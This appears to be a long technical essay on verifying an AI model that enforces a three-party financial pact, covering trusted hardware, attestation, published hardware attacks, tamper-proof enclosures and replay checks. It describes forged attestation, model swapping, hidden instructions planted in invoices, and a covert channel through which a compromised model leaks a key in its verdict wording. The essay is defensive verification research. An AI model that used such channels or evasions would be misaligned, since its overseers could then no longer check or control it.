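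Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct much of this from the outside, because NVIDIA has published few details and keeps most of the components closed. They found that commands to the GPU are encrypted but much of the bookkeeping around them is not, so a hostile host might reorder, repeat or drop commands. They could not determine how well the main path for model computations is protected, because its software is closed. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 also leaves its own memory and the direct links between GPUs unencrypted. The unencrypted links matter for the reserve because a 140-gigabyte model does not fit in one H100's 80 gigabytes of memory and would have to be split across GPUs. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both the memory and the links.

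Attestation can also cover individual decisions. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a system in which a language model scores grant applications. For each application, the TEE signs a record that links the hash of the original file, the hash of the cleaned-up text the model read, the measurement of the model and scoring rules, and the output. If every freeze order came with such a record, C could check whether the model had read the receipts C filed. The system also strips hidden text from the files and logs anything that looks like an instruction to the model, though Bicakci treats such manipulation as an unsolved problem.

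### Delivering the key share

The same 64 bytes let the factions give the enforcer its key share without B reading it. The virtual machine generates a fresh key pair in its protected memory and puts a hash of the public key in the report. Each faction checks the report on its own computer, then encrypts its message with that public key, so only the attested virtual machine can decrypt it.

The enforcer can then join the dealerless key generation as a fourth participant, with a threshold of three. Together, A and B know their own parabolas but only two points on C's, so they can't work out the enforcer's share.

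The share disappears from memory when the machine restarts. If the factions had to deliver it again each time, faction A could refuse once it expected a punishment. The machine can instead store the share on disk, encrypted with a key that the hardware will recreate only for the same software. A software update then requires a new delivery, so every faction whose contribution is needed must consent.

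### Agreeing on the expected measurement

All this assumes that C knows what the measurement should be. If C relies on A for the value, C learns only that the machine runs whatever A chose. A, B and C should each compile the human-readable source code on their own computers and calculate the measurement from the resulting machine code.

The three results will match only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always yields the same bytes. Asad and colleagues list things that prevent this: a compiler that makes arbitrary choices, a software library with no fixed version, or a date that the compiler writes into the program. Engineers can remove these causes, though doing so can take a lot of work for something as large as an operating system.

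Matching builds could still share a hidden flaw if all three factions use the same compiler. Unix co-creator Ken Thompson described this attack in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He altered a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. He then made it recognise its own source code and insert both alterations into any new compiler it built. After that he could delete the alterations from the source, so anyone who read the source of the login program or the compiler would find nothing wrong, but every new version would contain the flaw. If A supplied the compiler, all three factions could build the same compromised enforcer.

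In diverse double-compiling, which David Wheeler developed from 2005 in reply to Thompson, C compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler. The resulting program contains different bytes from the suspect compiler but should behave the same way. C then uses that program to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler is honest and its output is reproducible, the final result matches the suspect compiler byte for byte. If the suspect compiler contains a flaw like Thompson's, the two differ, unless the second compiler has a matching flaw. The second compiler can therefore be imperfect, as long as A could not have prepared it. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so C still has to read the source.

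The factions can't rebuild everything this way. In *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an engineer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs, points out that Google publishes the start-up firmware for its protected virtual machines only as a binary. Customers can check that they have Google's binary but not what it does. The engineer also describes an attack called BadAML, which uses hardware-description tables that the host passes to the virtual machine. Google's set-up does not measure these tables, and they can contain code that the operating system runs with access to protected memory. The factions would have to find and measure every such channel. NVIDIA's GPU firmware is also closed, and the weights come from training, which would cost any faction more to repeat than compiling code.

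### What happens after launch

Software that had the right measurement at launch can still be compromised while it runs. If a programming error lets an attacker overwrite part of its memory, the attacker can change what the program does without changing the launch measurement. Two research projects try to extend attestation to the running program.

*EXIA*, by Huang, Kao and colleagues, measures everything that enters the protected program from outside, because attacks of this kind begin with an unexpected input. A more privileged part of the TEE adds each input to a running hash, which the program cannot change even after an attacker takes it over. The user calculates the expected hash from the inputs that were actually sent, and rejects the answer if the two hashes differ. This added 0.47 per cent to the time for training a small GPT-2 language model, and 1.15 to 18.3 per cent to the time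 for one tiny image-recognition network, depending on how many images the network handled at once.

EXIA works only if the verifier knows all the inputs. Many commercial services can't meet this condition because their customers keep their data from each other, but the reserve can if the factions share one ledger and agree on the order of the filed records. C could then detect that B had discarded its receipts, because the running hash would not match.

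*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) checks that a program follows only the paths its code permits, on both the processor and the GPU. Most of the team works at NVIDIA. Earlier GPU checks confirmed only that nobody had altered the code when it was loaded, although other researchers had already hijacked GPU code while it ran. WarpGuard also detects when an attacker makes the processor launch a genuine GPU program other than the intended one. The prototype ran on a small board for robots, not on data-centre hardware, and its checks rely on the operating system and GPU drivers being uncompromised.

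Neither EXIA nor WarpGuard would detect an invoice with hidden instructions for the model. C and the others know the invoice's contents, so the invoice matches EXIA's expected hash. The model performs the same kinds of calculation for any text, so execution follows only paths that WarpGuard permits.

### What the protection costs

Confidential computing now slows models only slightly. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models with and without it on one server with Intel processors and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs.

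| Workload | Loss of speed with protection on |
|---|---|
| One GPU answering requests, with patched and well-configured software | Under 1% |
| Four GPUs answering requests, well configured | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs answering requests, well configured | About 3% |
| Standard software without these adjustments | 30–40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Most of the avoidable slowdown comes from the many small commands that the processor sends to the GPU. Protection increased the time per command from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. A simulated step of text generation with about 181 commands took 2.6 milliseconds without protection and 6.4 with it. When the software bundled the commands into one, the step took 2.5 milliseconds without protection and 2.6 with it. In training, the slowdown comes from encrypting the traffic between GPUs.

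Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, which develops tools for this technology, but each of their comparisons changed only the protection settings. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), an earlier survey, gives similar figures, with an overhead of under 7 per cent for a model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion. Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection withstands attack or measure how long attestation and start-up take.

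Methods that rely on mathematics instead of trusted chips are far slower. Duddu and He cite times of hundreds of seconds for each token, the short piece of text that a model produces at each step. At only 100 seconds a token, a 500-token verdict would take almost 14 hours. An enforcer that reads a few thousand invoices a quarter could accept even the 40 per cent loss.

### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

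In 2025, researchers broke the main server trusted execution environments (TEEs) in three attacks, using cheap devices fitted between the processor and its memory. All three attacks need physical access to the machine.

| Attack | Products | Cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, an older TEE for single programs, on servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Extracted a signing key in under 45 minutes and forged reports that Intel's own checking software accepted |
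| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with DDR4 memory | About $50 | Exposed secrets in protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines, on servers with the newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Extracted signing keys and forged an Intel report in about 15 minutes |

The forged TDX report contained meaningless measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The WireTap researchers also used a forged report to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that protects its data with SGX, and received the secret from which the network derives its keys. TEE.fail also affected NVIDIA's GPUs. The stolen keys let an attacker run AI workloads with no TEE protection while GPU attestation appears to succeed, according to SecurityWeek's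 *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. This is possible because the GPU's check depends on the processor's.

The makers do not regard these attacks as failures of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, but repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD takes the same position. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the way the chips encrypt memory. Identical data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, which leaks information. Only new hardware can fix this, and Sakurai does not expect it soon. AMD has added a start-up check against BadRAM, a related earlier attack.

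Some attacks don't require opening the machine. Asad and colleagues describe how researchers combined several firmware flaws to extract the root secret from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP chips, which let them forge reports for any firmware version. AMD patched the initial flaw.

### When the host is a rival

Commercial customers can often accept that AMD's security model excludes physical attacks. The model assumes that the cloud company's software may be hostile, but that the company won't attack its own chips. That is a reasonable assumption about a large provider, which guards its data centres well and could lose billions in business if it were caught attacking a customer. The assumption is weaker in the reserve, where B employs the guards, has months alone with the machine and a direct interest in the verdicts, and may have no other customers to lose.

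With a broken TEE, B could run a model of its own choice and send C a forged report with the agreed measurement, or it could leave the genuine enforcer running and copy the enforcer's key share out of memory. In the second case C would see nothing unusual, since the software and the report would both be correct. Either way, B would hold two of the four shares, and with A's help it could freeze C.

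The factions can reduce the damage by using three machines, one in each faction's building. If all three run the same package and must produce the same verdict, one honest host is enough to expose a difference. The factions should also split the enforcer's key share among the machines, because a full copy in each would give a thief three places to steal it. They must choose a threshold for the pieces, as with the main key. If all three pieces are needed, each faction can stop the enforcer by switching off its machine, and if two suffice, A and B can get the share. All these attacks require opening the hardware, so the factions might want a sealed enclosure that shows or responds to tampering.

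### Trusting the chip maker

Even with perfect physical security, the factions must trust the company that made the chip. That company is the root of trust, meaning that no deeper layer exists against which they could check its honesty. According to Asad and colleagues, users of AMD's system must trust that AMD put no back door into the silicon, keeps its root keys safe, issues genuine certificates, and has no exploitable holes in its firmware. They call this concentrated trust because users rely on one company instead of a cloud provider's many employees and programs.

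A government might compel that company to hand over its secrets. The Ritual engineer discusses American national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The United States issued over 11,000 of them in 2023. The engineer speculates that Intel and AMD keep the secrets from which each chip's keys derive, and that an order could force them to hand these over. Sakurai also states that the maker knows either the attestation key or the secret behind it. National security letters cover only certain types of customer record, so obtaining signing keys would probably require a different kind of order. Because of this risk, a rival could hardly accept American chips as a neutral way to verify a treaty with the United States, which would have the same objection to chips made in the rival's country.

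Using several makers reduces the risk only if the factions require agreement between machines that have no maker in common. Suppose each maker has an independent 5 per cent chance of being compromised. A machine that relies on both an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU then has about a 10 per cent chance of being unsound, because a compromise of either maker is enough. If two machines must agree and each relies on a different single maker, the chance that both are unsound is only 0.25 per cent. This arrangement is hard to obtain. In 2025, NVIDIA made the only GPUs with a TEE that were available on a large scale. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are also all American companies, so one government could put pressure on all three, and the 5 per cent risks would not be independent.

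An attestation report shows what a machine is running but not where it is. Someone could buy the same model of processor, take it apart at home, and pass it off as a machine in a guarded data centre. Sakurai's September 2026 proposal, TEE Anchor, addresses this by having the organisation that runs a machine sign a certificate for its chip's unique identifier. A verifier checks the usual report and confirms that the identifier in it matches the one in the certificate. This adds about 5 milliseconds, and the organisation can withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chip maker. Intel has a similar scheme for its own chips, and AMD has one meant for cloud companies. The Proof of Cloud Alliance sends people to inspect machines and keeps a shared register of them.

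TEE Anchor explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, so a certificate from B about B's building is worthless to C. A certificate that all three factions sign after inspecting one machine would be worth more, because B could no longer use a key stolen from another chip. The maker's certificate ties that key to the other chip's identifier. B would have to break open the inspected machine, and the factions could concentrate their guards and seals on it.

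### A correct report about a bad model

Even if every chip is uncompromised, nobody has touched the memory, and the reports match the value that C calculated for itself, the model may still favour A, because attestation, like a hash, identifies the weights without evaluating them. Bicakci notes this limit for his grant evaluator: "Remote attestation does not certify that the model made a good decision."

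The protection can even make a bad model harder to detect. Bicakci hides the weights and scoring rules so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them, and A could give the same reason for hiding the enforcer's weights from C. C would then have proof that the same secret model judged every case, but couldn't examine it. An independent auditor could test the model inside a TEE and publish attested results, but the results would only be as good as the tests. In Bicakci's system, a panel of people reads the model's report before anyone wins or loses a grant, whereas the enforcer's freeze order goes to the bank without that review.

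## Tamper-evident hardware and joint custody

B can open the machine in its own building whenever it likes, and the memory-bus attacks of 2025 require little more than that. C therefore wants a box that is either tamper-evident, meaning it shows afterwards that somebody opened it, or tamper-responsive, meaning it erases its keys or disables itself during the attempt, before the intruder can reach its secrets.

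### Seals and enclosures

The simplest protection is a seal, a hard-to-copy object that an intruder has to break, such as a numbered wire loop or a smear of glitter glue across a screw. Each faction photographs the seal when the box is closed and compares the photograph with the seal at its next visit. A seal doesn't keep anyone out, and C learns of a break only when it sends an inspector, perhaps months after B has copied the enforcer's key share. A tamper-evident enclosure does the same for the whole surface, so that a hole drilled in a side panel shows as clearly as an open lid.

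In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) expect that data centres could fairly easily adapt the seals and round-the-clock cameras that nuclear inspectors use. Some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but they think an operator could hardly tamper with a large fraction of its chips unnoticed. This is reassuring for a treaty that limits thousands of chips, but less so for the reserve, where B needs to open only one machine.

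A typical tamper-responsive enclosure has a fine conductive track running back and forth through its walls and a sensor that monitors the track's electrical resistance or capacitance. If a drill cuts the track, the reading changes and the device wipes its keys. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, voltage glitches and sudden temperature changes, and a battery keeps all the sensors running if the mains fails. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the top physical rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware. None of the four has been publicly broken, though an older IBM model has. Petrie and Aarne still judge that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures of 2025, and they can't estimate what each break would cost.

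The device can also compute the key from small electrical irregularities in its enclosure's conductive mesh, since no two meshes are exactly alike. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function, or PUF. The device stores no key while it is off, and a hole in the mesh changes the irregularities, so the device can't compute the right key again. But measuring them may take seconds, long enough for some attacks to succeed, and the key still passes through ordinary circuits during use, where a fine probe might read it. Petrie and Aarne suggest adding active sensors, which react in milliseconds.

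| Protection | When C learns of an intrusion | What a power cut does |
|---|---|---|
| Seal or tamper-evident enclosure | At the next inspection | Nothing, since neither needs power |
| Tamper-responsive enclosure | When the machine stops signing | The sensors run on battery, and the device must erase its keys before the battery dies |
| Self-keying enclosure (PUF) | When the machine fails to rebuild its key | The key can return with the power, but no active sensor is watching in the meantime |

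A box that erases its keys when tampered with stops B from stealing the enforcer's share, but it also lets B destroy the share by drilling into the box. A freeze would then need the signatures of all three factions, and a guilty A would refuse. Some designers also disable the chip, because a treaty may need to stop a cheat from using it for anything else. Security BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) describes experiments that physically destroyed GPUs, although several set-ups left the chip intact and the destruction mechanism had not yet been connected to a tamper sensor. In the reserve, destroying the machine would only help B sabotage the enforcer.

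### Heat and repairs

These enclosures were first built for small cryptographic devices, and AI servers are much harder to enclose. An NVIDIA B200 can give off 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater, and all of that heat has to cross the protective wall. If the wall sits between the chip and its cooler, it must be very thin and conduct heat well. If it sits further out, air or liquid has to pass through it. For air, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path for a probe, with a radio sensor monitoring the foam's shape. For liquid, a closed loop inside the box could pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

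Repairs are the other difficulty, since every opening gives B a chance to interfere. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses figures from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model, in which 16,384 GPUs suffered 419 interruptions in 54 days, or about one for every 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, an enclosure with 72 GPUs would have an interruption roughly once a month, and one with eight GPUs every 260 days. Some interruptions need no repair, and spare GPUs inside the box would postpone the first opening. The reserve's enforcer would have fewer interruptions because it is small. A model of 140 gigabytes might run on four GPUs, which would have an interruption about every 17 months.

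### The flexHEG design

The most developed proposal for AI chips that rivals could trust combines an enclosure with a second processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls the design flexHEG and credits the original concept to co-author David Dalrymple, also known as davidad. The second processor, called the guarantee processor, is a small chip with a public design that sits between the AI chip and the outside world. The enclosure holds both chips and all their memory, so a device like those used in the 2025 attacks would have to get through it first.

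For the reserve, the weights and filed records could arrive encrypted, and the guarantee processor would decrypt them, hash them and check them against the agreed rules before passing them to the AI chip. It would then encrypt and sign the AI chip's output. If someone breached the enclosure, another circuit would wipe both chips' secrets, including the signing key, and could also blow microscopic fuses that make the AI chip useless. This circuit would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

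The factions would then have to audit a small, open chip instead of relying on NVIDIA's closed firmware. The guarantee processor controls everything that goes in or out of the AI chip, so it can treat that chip as a black box. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links would need about 3 per cent of that chip's computing power.

By late 2026 flexHEG was still mainly a design on paper. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power consumption. According to a job advertisement, TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware, and a project listed in the PL Network directory claims to have demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof hardware. Oxford's Hardware AI Governance Lab expected to release its first design profile in late 2026, with proof-of-concept systems to follow. Petrie and Aarne estimated in 2025 that a version built into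 the chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older hardware from frontier AI work, counting from when a manufacturer started on it. Replacing a removable part, such as the network card, would be faster. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple call for a publicly funded research programme to speed this up.

The designers are confident that some version can work, but accept that early versions may have weaker security and simpler rules. In *flexHEG*, Davidad thinks a defender can make software free of exploitable bugs, but finds it "less clearly possible" to secure hardware against physical and electromagnetic attack. He divides the design into six smaller problems and says some are still unsolved.

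Outside assessments are less favorable. Ansari grades flexHEG "requires R&D", which he reserves for plausible ideas without a working prototype. He warns that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published the performance cost of sending all of a chip's traffic through it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list tamper-proof server enclosures among the open research problems. They expect that states could get around hardware-based checks until research advances substantially. Commercial chips won't provide the missing protections soon either, because hardware security features take years to develop, according to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026).

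Ansari also argues that treaty hardware only needs to be tamper-evident, like International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards, not absolutely tamper-proof. That standard works if punishment after the fact is enough. The factions can reverse a wrongful freeze once they find a broken seal, but they may never recover money that left the reserve in the meantime.

### Three ways to trust one design

Even if the enclosure were perfect, C would still ask who designed it. Aarne and Petrie describe three ways rivals could come to trust the same hardware.

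The quickest option is for the factions to vet an existing design. But makers of commercial security chips defend against weaker attackers, rush their products to market and often tie the security functions to their own closed systems. Open projects such as OpenTitan, a public design for a security chip, are a better start. A published design can still contain a subtle weakness, though. Many cryptographers suspect that the US National Security Agency planted one in Dual_EC_DRBG, a published standard for generating random numbers. If faction A proposed a design with such a flaw and shared the secret with B, C would have to find it alone.

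The factions could design new hardware together. Each would have to justify every choice to the others, so a strange constant or an unnecessary wire would attract questions. Aarne and Petrie think joint design may be most necessary for the enclosure, because physical protection is a less mature science than cryptography and nobody can prove a wall correct as they can a small program. Factions A and B could still hide a weakness from C if C's engineers were less skilled, but they would have to justify the flawed part of the design to those engineers.

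Or they could duplicate the parts. In the two-bloc version, each bloc builds a guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device locks if the outputs differ. The blocs also build separate enclosures, one inside the other, to protect the circuit that compares the outputs. Duplication costs more, but Aarne and Petrie argue that a rise in overhead from, say, 5 to 10 per cent would not rule out the proposal. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device if they believed the blocs weren't colluding. If A and B built the parts for the reserve, C would have to believe the same of them, and they are the pair it fears most.

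C should therefore supply its own processor and enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting two of three processors outvote the third, but then A's and B's chips can outvote C's. Requiring all three to agree prevents this collusion, but it also lets any one faction stall the device by building a chip that disagrees.

Nested enclosures protect C better than a vote does. Even if A and B know how to get through their own layers, they still have to get through C's. But C's layer will be only as strong as C's engineering, and C may be the weakest engineer of the three. A breach report from any layer also erases the key share, so a faction could build its layer to raise a false alarm when the enforcer acts against it.

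Aarne and Petrie also suggest that each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want an enclosure its rival can't open. In the reserve, B hosts the machine, so A or C should build the enclosure, and with A and B colluding, C has to build it. Aarne and Petrie don't recommend having a rival build the guarantee processor, because a hidden flaw in it could let the maker restrict its rival's chips.

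### Alterations inside the chip

Even if all three factions trust the design, the factory may build something else. A chip's logic consists of a very large number of small standard blocks, called cells, that each perform a simple operation. For example, an XOR cell outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR cell outputs 1 when they match. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) found pairs of cells with opposite functions, like these, that look the same in an electron microscope image taken from the back of the chip.

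The study compared cells in published images of four chips with feature sizes from 90 down to 28 nanometres. All four contained pairs of lookalike cells, and the 28-nanometre chip was markedly worse than the others. Modern AI chips use still smaller features, so they may be at least as vulnerable. The study also swapped lookalike cells in Ibex, an open-source processor core, to create a backdoor that could give a program privileges it should not have. Ibex is also the core of OpenTitan, so the result is directly relevant to guarantee processors.

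The finding is limited to attackers who replace one cell with another from the same library, and the team didn't try electrical tests. More expensive imaging, which shows how the factory chemically treated the silicon, might separate some of the lookalikes. Designers can also leave out the lookalike cells with very little overhead. The factions could insist on this for their own guarantee processor, but not for an NVIDIA GPU.

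Another defence is to use an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the owner configures after delivery. Petrie and Aarne note that the owner can choose among many equivalent configurations, so the factory can't know where a malicious change would take effect. But *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys countermeasures and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection.

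### Opening a random sample

High-resolution inspection normally destroys the chip, because the inspector grinds and etches it away to photograph its layers. The factions therefore have to inspect some machines and infer that the others are the same.

Suppose B delivers 20 machines, two of them altered, and the factions open 10 at random. The first altered machine is left unopened with probability 10/20. If it is, nine of the other 19 machines are also unopened, so the second altered machine is among them with probability 9/19. The chance of missing both is 10/20 × 9/19, or about 24 per cent. In that case, the factions would install machines from a batch they believed to be clean.

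Opening more machines quickly reduces the chance of missing both altered ones. With 15 opened, the chance is 5/20 × 4/19, about 5 per cent. If the factions need only three machines and open the other 17, it falls to 1.6 per cent, but they have to buy 20 servers to use three. If B altered only one machine, opening 10 would miss it half the time.

These figures apply only if an inspector always recognises an altered chip. If each altered machine looked normal half the time when opened, the chance of missing both would rise from 24 to 56 per cent. If the alteration used only invisible inversions, microscope images like those in the study would never show it, however many machines the factions opened.

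The choice must also be random in a way that every faction can check, because B would like to steer the inspectors towards clean machines. Cankaya and colleagues use a coin-flip protocol for a similar purpose. Each side picks a random number and publishes its hash. Once all the hashes are published, the sides reveal their numbers, and a fixed formula combines them to select the machines. Nobody can change a number after seeing the others, so a single honest participant makes the result unpredictable. B could still refuse to reveal its number if it disliked the outcome, and the factions should treat that refusal as a failed inspection.

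### What warhead inspectors learned

Nuclear disarmament is the closest precedent. Inspectors may need to confirm that a container holds a genuine warhead, but a full measurement of its radiation would reveal the warhead's design. One answer is an information barrier, a sealed instrument that takes the measurement and displays only a green or red light. The host suspects that an instrument supplied by the inspectors would record more than it shows, and the inspectors suspect that one supplied by the host would turn green for anything.

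Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began working on this together in 2007. Engineers from both countries designed an information barrier that tests for weapons-type plutonium. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, Norwegians played the state with the warhead and British participants played the inspectors, with a radioactive cobalt source in place of the weapon.

Their work showed how hard it is for inspectors to trust equipment that the host supplies or keeps. Safety and security rules at a weapons site let the host decide which devices may come near a warhead, and afterwards the host has good reason not to let a device leave for examination. Joint design helped because each side understood what the instrument was supposed to do, but it did not show that a particular unit had remained unchanged in the host's hands. A common remedy is for the host to supply several identical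 units, from which the inspectors choose one to use and another to take apart at home. The factions could do the same with the enforcer's machines, though this protects C only until B has unsupervised access to the machine left in use.

Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser proposed another remedy in 2019. They built a radiation-measuring system around the 6502, a processor from the 1970s, reasoning that its makers could hardly have planted a backdoor for a warhead inspection decades later. A language model needs modern chips, but a simple device that monitors seals or compares outputs could use an old processor like this one.

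The design by Cankaya and colleagues monitors the fibres that connect a data centre to the outside, and it needs no processor that both sides trust. The inspecting side's own processor hashes all the traffic and sends the hashes home along a separate fibre. A passive splitter, which divides a beam of light without any electronics, gives the host a copy, so the host can confirm that only the expected hashes leave. A device controlled by the host sends the hashes on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry a message.

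In the reserve, C could keep such a processor in B's building and catch dropped receipts, as EXIA would, but without trusting the chips in B's machine. The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small group of engineers, but nobody has tested the complete design. The design also depends on people watching the building, because a hidden radio would bypass the fibre.

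An enforcer can also leak more secrets than a warhead instrument with two lights, because the wording of its verdicts can carry hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that such a channel can still carry about 0.1 bits per token after checkers have recomputed the output. At that rate, a compromised machine could leak a 256-bit key share in roughly 2,560 tokens, or about five verdicts of 500 tokens. This is a worst case in which the attacker controls every word choice, and the team expects that exactly repeatable computation could push the rate towards zero.

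### Where to put the machines

The machines could be kept on neutral ground, such as a country with no claim on the reserve. The host country, instead of B, would then have months alone with the hardware. Even with no interest in the verdicts, it may accept a bribe or yield to a powerful neighbour, and it could switch off the enforcer as easily as B could.

A jointly guarded room would let the machines stay in B's building. Each faction posts a guard, runs its own camera and holds the key to one of three locks on the door. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes something like an electronic version, in which outsiders can view tamper-evident cameras and check the records of who entered. Aarne says this still needs research and common standards. Guards from A and B would outnumber C's guard, who needs only to raise an alarm. Because B controls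 the telephone line, C's guard should send a coded all-clear at fixed times, so that a missed signal raises the alarm. Petrie and Aarne suggest the same kind of regular signal for sealed chips.

The factions could also gather information from people at any of these sites, since a technician who helped to open the box knows things that a seal cannot record. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among the methods that need little new technology, though their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices B has and how loyal they are.

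The third option is to put one machine in each faction's building, the same arrangement that exposes a forged attestation report. C no longer relies on B's building, but the factions need a rule for what happens when the sites disagree or one stops responding.

### How many sites

Comparing the sites' verdicts exposes a false one, but the system needs more than that to keep working while one site lies or fails. Suppose there are three sites and the bank obeys any order that two of them sign, so that the reserve survives if one site breaks down. B's site could show A's site a record of an overdraft by C, and the two would sign a freeze. B's site could then show C's site a clean ledger, and those two would sign an order to release the money. The bank would receive two contradictory orders, each with two valid signatures, although only B had cheated.

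A fourth site solves this if the bank requires three signatures. Two contradictory orders would need six signatures in total, so at least two of the four sites would have to sign both. At most one site is dishonest, and an honest site never signs both orders, so the two orders can't both get enough signatures. If one site is down, the other three can still act.

In general, tolerating f faulty sites takes 3f + 1 sites. With n sites, up to f may never answer, so the bank can't wait for more than n − f signatures. Any two groups of that size share at least n − 2f members. To guarantee that at least one shared member is honest, n − 2f must be larger than f, so n must be at least 3f + 1. Keys needed only 2f + 1 holders because every signing group then includes an honest member, but that alone doesn't stop two groups from approving contradictory orders. The factions could use fewer sites if messages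 always arrived on time, but B could delay them deliberately.

With three factions and one neutral host, the reserve has the four sites it needs to tolerate one cheat. To tolerate A and B cheating together, it needs seven sites and five signatures. Giving each faction more sites wouldn't help, since A and B would always control two-thirds of the factions' sites. If each faction had one site, four independent hosts that A and B couldn't buy would have to provide the rest.

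Each of the four sites would hold a piece of the enforcer's key share, and any three pieces would be enough to use it. If B cuts the power to its site, the other three can still use the share, but if A's site then refuses to sign A's punishment, the enforcer can't act. The pact therefore needs to define how long a site may go without responding and penalize the host of any site that exceeds the limit. Otherwise B could shut down its site whenever A is about to face a freeze and blame the outage on a storm.

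The type of enclosure determines what remains in B's machine after the outage. A self-keying box can rebuild its key and recover its piece when the power returns. A box that relies on sensors will have erased its piece before the battery ran out. In that case, the other three sites can compute a replacement together without asking B. They should inspect B's hardware before delivering the replacement, because B may have opened the box during the outage.

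## Checking decisions by recomputing them

C can also check the enforcer without relying on seals or on B's chips. If C has the same weights, code and documents, it can repeat the calculation on its own machine and compare the verdicts. A forged attestation report would then help B little. But C needs an exact record of what went into the original calculation, and two untampered machines often give slightly different answers to the same question. C also needs a copy of the weights, which it could use to cheat.

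### The decision log

For every decision, the enforcer logs the full text the model received, the hash of the software package, the model's output and a random seed. Language models usually choose each token partly at random. A computer derives this randomness from a starting number, the seed, so the same seed leads to the same choices.

Each entry also includes the hash of the entry before it, which makes the log a hash chain, like AMD's measurement of memory blocks. To alter an entry from March, B would have to rewrite every later entry, and the factions would notice because each keeps the latest hash. B could still write two logs and show one to A and the other to C, so the factions should compare their latest hashes over a line that B doesn't control.

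C shouldn't have to download the whole chain to check one entry. The enforcer can hash a quarter's entries in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and continue until one hash remains. With this structure, called a Merkle tree, 12 hashes are enough to show that an entry belongs to a set of 4,096.

A signed log doesn't prove that the model wrote the verdicts in it. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares such a log to a logbook that the crew writes itself. If B swaps the model, the log will still be tidy and its signatures valid. Replaying the entries can expose the swap, but Sokolov notes that this requires the settings, the random generator's starting state and the same numerical software.

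B must not choose the seed either. If the model would convict C one time in ten, B could try seeds until it got a conviction. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) prevents this by hashing the prompt, a fingerprint of the weights and a number chosen by the client, then computing the seed from that hash. The factions could produce the number with the coin-flip protocol that selects machines for inspection. They could instead remove the randomness by always taking the model's most likely token.

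### Why honest replays differ

Computers usually store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

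A GPU does a huge number of such additions for each token. Their order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the GPU is handling in the same batch. A rounding difference can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores the model picks, and every later token may then change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times on the model Qwen-3-235B without random choices and got 80 different answers.

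C should therefore feed the recorded verdict through the model and check, at each position, which token the model would have chosen next. If C instead generated a new verdict and compared the two texts, an early difference could make the rest of the comparison useless. Feeding the recorded verdict through the model is also often three to five times faster than generating a new one, because the GPU can process all the positions at once.

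Karvonen and colleagues propose Token-DiFR, which uses the same random seed for the original run and the replay. Many systems choose a token by adding a random number to the model's score for each candidate and taking the highest total. With a shared seed, the random numbers are identical, so any disagreement between honest machines comes from rounding. The checker measures how far the recorded token's total falls below the highest total and averages this gap over many tokens.

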